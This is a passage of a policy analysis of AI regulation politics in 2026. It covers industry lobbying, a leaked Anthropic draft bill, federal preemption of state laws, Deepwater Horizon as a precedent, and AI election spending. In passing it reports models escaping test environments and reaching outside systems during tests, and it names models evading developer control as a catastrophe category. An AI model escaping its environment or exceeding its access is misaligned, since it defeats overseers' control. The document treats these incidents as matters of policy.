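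The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but it cannot show how well they work. Journalists report conflict more than quiet agreement, and four prominent events are weak evidence about an ordinary year. The study also counts the claim about innovation as a capture pattern, which makes it hard to distinguish manipulation from a sincere argument that may be right. The EU passed the AI Act despite the lobbying.

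Public comments allow a more direct test, since American agencies invite written comments on proposed rules and must consider them. Some fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

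At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, and trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to their trade associations.

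Companies might still get the rules they want with fewer citations. The study doesn't rule this out, because it measured what commenters supplied and not what agencies did with it. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study they cite found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency mentioned a comment, the binding text of the rule did not change. Companies can also lobby Congress, testify before it, or write a bill themselves.

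### The bill that Anthropic wrote

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the policies Anthropic had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Anthropic's draft, like the FRONTIER Act, would have outside evaluators examine the largest developers, and both texts define a catastrophe much as SB 53 does. The draft would let the government block a model only if harm on that scale was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Harm from a chemical weapon or a power grid accident might not qualify.

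The table compares the most disputed parts. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes most of the differences, and PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, lists the state laws that the FRONTIER Act would override.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may assess the largest developers | Evaluators with a licence from the Commerce Department | Evaluators who register with the department and certify themselves |
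| Standards for evaluators | The department writes them | The department may not set any |
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Secretary issues an order, and the company can challenge it | The department has to persuade a federal court first |
| State rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden |
| State orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | No specific ban | Banned |

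Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim, who is highly critical of the draft, credits its rules on protecting models from theft, on models that escape their test environments, and on the risks of automated AI research.

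### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

Bullock expected self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's draft removes even the threat of losing a licence, so its evaluators would have less reason to be strict than Gujarat's state-certified auditors had under the old system.

Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the court would have to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on sale. He argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get an order against a dangerous model than under existing law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model.

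Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against abuse. He compared the court order to how officials handle urgent dangers in workplaces or from chemicals. He said the bar should not be so high that officials could never use the power, and that the draft did not change the government's export controls or other national security powers. Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse after the Fable 5 order in June.

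Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas an AI disaster could be irreversible. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court.

The disagreement depends largely on how much damage one expects. In the earlier example, a new model brings in $18.5 million a day. If a court needs ten days to decide, blocking the model until then costs the company $185 million. If the feared disaster would cost $1 billion, blocking first is worth it only if the chance of disaster during those ten days is above 18.5%. If it would cost $1 trillion, a chance of about one in 5,400 is enough. This comparison excludes users' losses while the model is unavailable, which matter more if many businesses depend on it.

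A company that feared only abuse of the power to suspend could accept an immediate order followed by a hearing within days, much like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's choice to require a court order before any suspension protects it from an official's mistake, but also lets it keep selling until a court rules, even when the official is right.

Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He welcomed further discussion of the blocking power. He also said the thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

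EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that on December 7, Amodei said his team had prepared the legislative text because congressional offices asked for it. He described it as short of a formal bill and had not read it himself. The Chinese report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that he called the override of state laws too broad and took responsibility for the mistakes.

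In the same statement, Amodei said he had worked closely on SB 1047 in 2024 because he believed Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, worked with lawyers to turn one into formal text, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. Online critics asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and some accused him of trying to suppress free open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's.

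Amodei's account fits both the bootlegger, who backs regulation for profit, and the Baptist, who backs it on principle. Anthropic's amendments weakened the state's power to act before a disaster, which suited a company that sells AI. But the other large companies wanted the bill to fail, while Anthropic came to support it cautiously. Amodei also said the company had since promoted laws stronger than SB 53 in five states and had helped Illinois pass its law with mandatory audits. A company interested only in weak rules would not have done that, though the leaked draft would have overridden the Illinois law.

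By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the draft is at most an attempt at capture, because Congress did not adopt it. Critics could compare it with the FRONTIER Act only because someone leaked it, and Anthropic promised changes within days. If a congressional office had quietly copied the text into its own bill, the clauses would have been much harder to trace to Anthropic.

### Overriding state laws as the price of support

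In return for accepting federal rules, the industry most wanted preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Trump administration wanted it too. Bullock writes that before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the administration had dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to override state laws.

Preemption would save a large developer only a modest amount, although the usual argument for it is that companies should not have to satisfy fifty different sets of rules. If each of the fifty states required its own paperwork at a cost of $5 million a year, the total would be $250 million, or about 0.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. The same cost would be a much larger share of a small developer's revenue, but most of the state laws on frontier AI exempt small developers.

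Preemption is worth far more to a large company as protection against future state laws than as relief from paperwork. If one large state required a 60-day wait before release, and a developer held its model back everywhere to avoid running two versions of its service, the delay in the earlier example would cost $1.1 billion per model, more than four times the yearly cost of paperwork for all fifty states. The industry therefore gains far more from a federal law that also prevents states from delaying or suspending models, as Anthropic's draft partly did, than from one that overrides only disclosure rules.

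There are also good public reasons for preemption. A model is the same product in every state, and a single national regulator could hire experts whom most states could not. Cimino compared AI to nuclear power, where federal law controls reactor safety. But nuclear preemption came with federal licensing, and states kept considerable power. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep its moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had acted for economic reasons, not to regulate safety. Similarly, an AI company that made concessions in exchange for preemption might find that states could still limit its data centres.

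The federal proposals of 2026 changed course on this point within six months.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| June | Obernolte and Trahan's first draft | Overrides state AI safety laws for three years |
| July | FRONTIER Act | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| September | Senate negotiators' draft | Overrides state AI laws |
| October | Anthropic's draft | Overrides the same rules as the FRONTIER Act and bars states from suspending models |
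| November | SAFE AI Act outline | Sets a minimum that states may exceed |
| December | MONITOR Act | No override |

OpenAI's June framework proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. If the federal law matched the strictest state law, the public would lose little at first, but it could lose more later, when states could no longer try stronger rules.

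Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its override of state laws would do more harm than good. He wanted Congress to fix the draft and pass it. In September, Stan reported that Senate negotiators were offering a better deal, in which companies would accept a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models in return for the override.

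An override that had deprived the public of a few disclosure rules in June could by November deprive it of the strictest AI laws in the country, because California was considering an emergency shutdown power and a cap on research computing. The FRONTIER Act's override would probably have stopped California from requiring the audited compute reports that a research cap needs, and Anthropic's draft would have stopped it from shutting down a model over catastrophic risk.

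The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, who include a Republican, chose to let states go further. Senator Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, represents California, which has the most state law to protect. Neither bill has had to win a majority yet. Cimino said some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that doesn't constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. Their votes may be necessary, so the override of state law could return during negotiations.

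A federal override that took effect immediately would end the Illinois audits long before the FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators could replace them. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying the override until the federal evaluators had begun work. The delay would cost almost nothing for a company that already complies with the Illinois law.

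## When public attention outweighs industry opposition

The revenue a company would lose under a rule predicts how hard it will fight the rule, but not how much it will achieve by fighting. Suppose, hypothetically, that an industry can pay for advertisements that take 2% of the vote from a legislator who defies it. If 1% of voters follow the issue and a quarter of them would change their vote over it, a legislator who sides with the industry loses only 0.25% of the vote. If 20% of voters follow it, that legislator loses 5%, so the advertisements no longer deter legislators from supporting the rule. The company would lose the same revenue under the rule in both cases.

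### Who pays, who gains and who is watching

The political scientist James Q. Wilson studied nine American regulatory agencies for *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) and sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The table's ordinary examples come from Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

| Kind of politics | Who pays | Who gains | Ordinary example | Example from AI |
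|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Many | A few | Federal spending on rivers and harbours | A shield against lawsuits over AI disasters |
| Entrepreneurial | A few | Many | Closing a tax loophole | Approval before release |
| Interest group | A few | A few others | Telecommunications rules | Bans on chip sales to China |
| Majoritarian | Many | Many | Higher welfare payments | A government testing centre that taxpayers fund |

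Most AI rules that limit revenue are examples of entrepreneurial politics. A handful of developers would lose money, while the benefit, a smaller chance of disaster, would be spread over everyone. Such a rule normally fails unless somebody, the "entrepreneur", makes the public care about it.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups, argues that organisation matters more than who pays. About 80% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted stronger background checks on people who buy guns at gun shows, yet Congress repeatedly rejected them. The National Rifle Association could reward and punish politicians, whereas future victims of gun violence don't know who they are. Future victims of an AI disaster don't know who they are either. Public attention alone isn't enough. The Occupy Wall Street protesters filled the news in 2011 but never agreed on a political programme,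 and the chapter concludes that they changed nothing.

*Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010), a study of takeover rules in Europe and Japan, reaches a related conclusion, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is how much voters care about an issue. Managers usually win on technical matters that voters ignore, because officials depend on their expertise and nobody else is involved. Mark A. Smith studied more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and, according to American Affairs, found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

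### A drilling ban and a safety rule after Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, killing 11 workers and sinking the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Oil poured out for almost three months. Within six months of the explosion, the US government had imposed both a limit on the industry's activity and a compliance rule.

The Interior Department limited drilling first. On May 28 it suspended new deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. Ten days later Hornbeck Offshore, which supplies ships to drilling companies, sued along with about 40 other companies. The Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013) describes the dispute. The department had said that seven experts reviewed its safety report, but five of them had never reviewed or agreed to the six-month ban. On June 22 a district judge blocked the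 ban, finding that the companies would probably show it was arbitrary. The department issued a second ban on July 12 with the same scope and a longer explanation, then lifted it on October 12, about seven weeks early and four and a half months after the first ban began.

People disagreed sharply about the ban's economic cost. Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana called it "unnecessary, ill-conceived" and a second economic disaster for the Gulf Coast, according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. The Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010), which opposed the ban, forecast $2.1 billion in lost output and 8,169 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast. In September, the government estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. WBUR (2010) reported that most rig workers had kept their jobs because companies used the time for repairs or held on to skilled staff.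 A later study from Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that jobs and wages rose in the Louisiana parishes most dependent on oil. But billions of dollars of clean-up spending arrived in the same months, so the rise doesn't show that the ban had no economic cost.

The compliance rule went back much further, to 2006, when the regulator first suggested requiring offshore operators to run a safety management system, a written programme for analysing hazards, training workers and investigating accidents. The industry had published a standard for such programmes in 1993 but wanted it to stay voluntary. In September 2009, seven months before the explosion, the Offshore Operators Committee and American Petroleum Institute (2009) wrote that they saw "no compelling reason" to make the programmes mandatory. They said the industry's safety record was admirable and mandatory programmes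 often turn into paperwork.

The regulator published the final rule on October 15, 2010, three days after the ban ended. According to BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), only 54% of offshore operators had a safety management system by 2009. The largest operators all had one already, so they faced no set-up cost, and maintaining it would cost each about $1.7 million a year. A small operator starting from nothing would pay $147,000 to set one up and then $80,000 a year to maintain it.

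| | Drilling ban | Safety management rule |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on income | Stopped new deepwater wells | Added a mostly fixed cost |
| Cost | About $2.1 billion in lost Gulf output, by a critic's estimate | $80,000 to $1.7 million per operator each year, after set-up |
| Industry's response | A lawsuit within ten days | Years of letters and meetings asking to keep it voluntary |
| How long it lasted | Four and a half months | Still in force in 2026 |

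Public attention to the spill overcame industry opposition twice, but only the cheaper measure lasted. The comparison is a little unfair to the ban, because the government always meant it to be temporary. The ban gave the government time to write other rules, some of which also affected drilling. On September 30 the department set new requirements for well casing, cementing and the devices that seal a well in an emergency. Companies had to meet these to get a permit, and some called them a "de facto moratorium".

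Public anger turned a four-year-old proposal for a safety management rule into law and made it broader. The draft had required four parts of the industry's standard, while the final rule required all 13. The industry still shaped the wording. In a 2009 letter, it had asked that, if the regulator insisted on a rule, the rule refer to the existing standard instead of rewriting it, and the final rule mostly did so.

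### AI in the news, from spring to autumn 2026

Politicians and campaigners have responded to a series of disclosures about AI, rather than to a single event as visible as an oil spill. In July Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model's escape from its test environment as a reason to pass the FRONTIER Act. Disclosures that models had reached outside systems during tests influenced the White House accord, and similar incidents prompted a Senate bill on liability for hacking by AI agents and the November lawsuit to halt development.

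Insiders filled much of the role of Wilson's entrepreneurs. The July open letter came from employees of the leading AI companies. Hashim and Irwin report that David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team in October with an essay arguing that frontier laboratories should run like nuclear plants or busy airports. OpenAI fired three employees around the same time, and one said they believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Yoshua Bengio, who had helped write the EU's code of practice, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

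Public attention did not get AI safety bills moving in Congress in September. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached a full House vote. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Josh Hawley had his own safety bill. Senators told Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that none of these proposals was moving.

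Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of agreement partly to President Trump, who still opposed regulation. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published two weeks later, Congress could plausibly pass only one measure before the November elections, a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs.

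### The Manhattan primary

The industry had meanwhile tried to influence regulation through election spending. In August 2025 OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million to support light regulation. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give the money to candidates. Anthropic backed a rival network, Public First, which supports candidates who favour safety rules.

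The June 23, 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, effectively chose the district's next member of Congress. One candidate was Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and groups on the other side spent $19 million for him, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's share at about $13 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*.

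Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 39% to 35% with 85% of votes counted, as the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported. Leading the Future could claim a win, but Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores and told both companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

The race is weak evidence of how AI money affects elections. Lasher was the favourite, had the retiring member's endorsement, and received $10 million in support from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Other races are no clearer, because AI super PACs mostly support sitting members, who usually win anyway. By late June these groups had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections, about $22 million of it against strict rules and nearly $28 million for them. More than half of the total went into this one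 primary.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Those who pushed for rules without the industry's input could expect an attack, though Public First would help anyone who pushed for rules. Before the vote, Bores had warned that the attacks would scare legislators off. The number of AI bills that appeared between July and December suggests that few were scared off, though nobody knows how many bills legislators decided not to write.

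The primary also shows how AI politics had changed since SB 1047. In Wilson's terms, safety rules used to have organised opponents and a scattered public on the other side, but now both sides had organisations, money and a company behind them. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) observes that loud politics tends to divide businesses, which lets governments play them off against each other. For example, once large British banks saw after the financial crisis that the government would impose structural reforms, each fought for its own exemptions instead of for the industry.

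### What voters said

Polls gave politicians reasons both to act and to wait.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March 2026 | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 57% of voters said they do |
| Blue Rose Research, more than 6,000 respondents | The importance of 39 issues | AI ranked 29th, though its importance had risen the most |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Whether AI and data centres weighed heavily on the choice of candidate | More than half of voters said they did |

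These results are compatible because the questions differ. The March question measures opinion, and people can hold opinions that never affect their vote. The ranking compares AI with prices, health care and 36 other subjects. The exit poll mentions AI by name, which tends to raise the number who call it important, and groups it with data centres, so its majority would include voters angry about an electricity bill as well as those who feared a rogue model. None of the three figures shows how many voters want companies to slow down, so neither side can fairly cite them for or against a pacing rule.

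AI probably became more important to voters between the spring and November, but the two NBC polls and the ranking can't show by how much. On Wilson's and Culpepper's accounts, the exact size of the increase matters less than what politicians believe about it, because politicians respond to the voters they expect to hear from.

### The midterms and what Congress has passed

On November 3 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The party also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more states.

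The victory alone doesn't make a strict federal law likely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats there need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which is at least 11 more votes than the Democrats have in the Senate and 31 more than their 259 in the House. The states have fewer obstacles, but many of the winning candidates there had promised action on data centres and surveillance, not on dangerous models.

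The new majority also has to decide who writes the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. In November, some of the Democrats who will lead existing committees lobbied against it to protect their jurisdiction. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee, and Schumer hasn't said what he thinks of the idea. Faisal (2026) described the result so far as "a stack of proposals and no law" in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, which relays a New York Times report.

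The stack is nonetheless very different from what existed in the spring.

| Requirement | Spring 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | Law in California and New York | Still no federal law |
| Outside audits | Removed from both of those laws before signing | Law in Illinois; in federal bills; a promise by six companies to the White House |
| Emergency orders against a model | Missing from the newer state bills | In several federal bills; law nowhere |
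| Approval before release | An idea inside the White House, which in June ruled out making it mandatory | In a Senate bill; an informal version in practice |
| Limits on the pace of research | An idea in researchers' papers and a draft treaty | In a federal outline and a California bill; a separate federal bill would ban superintelligence |
| A halt to new data centres | A bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, and state proposals | In force for the largest centres in New York, by the governor's order |

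Public attention moved the costly requirements from ideas into legislative text within about eight months, but not yet into law. The requirements that became state law are the ones that add a fixed cost, as the profit formula would predict. The main exception, New York's pause on data centres, came from a governor acting alone, as the drilling ban did. As of December 5, Congress had passed no law that sets safety requirements for frontier developers.

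### Whether attention will last long enough

Sceptics can accept all this and still expect the companies to win, because public attention fades before officials write the technical rules. Culpepper argues that voters have limited attention and so discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time. He finds that quiet dealing between business and government survived the noisy politics of the 2010s.

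The federal bills leave many decisions for that quieter period. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, lets the Commerce Department decide when a company must act on an audit. The companies would send experts to every meeting about those rules, and few voters would know the meetings were happening. Tobacco is a discouraging precedent, since the FDA took more than fifteen years to propose using its strongest power over nicotine.

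Offshore drilling is a more mixed case. The safety management rule of October 2010 let operators use their own staff as auditors. A later revision, which BSEE's *Revisions to SEMS Final Rule (SEMS II)* summarises, required independent third parties to do the audits. The regulator made the rule stricter after news coverage of the oil had faded, and it has since published an analysis of a fourth cycle of audits. It could do so because the rule already existed and an agency had the job of enforcing it, whereas the ban left behind no such rule or agency.

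AI may also hold the public's attention longer than the Deepwater Horizon oil spill did. That well stopped leaking in July 2010, while AI developers keep releasing new models, and several have promised to disclose what goes wrong. But a year could pass without a major incident, and voters who turned out over electricity bills might then be satisfied with cheaper electricity. Legislators who want a costly requirement to survive such a year could write the waiting period or the auditor's powers into the statute while the public is still watching. The drawback is that Congress would have to amend the law whenever changes in the technology made those provisions outdated.
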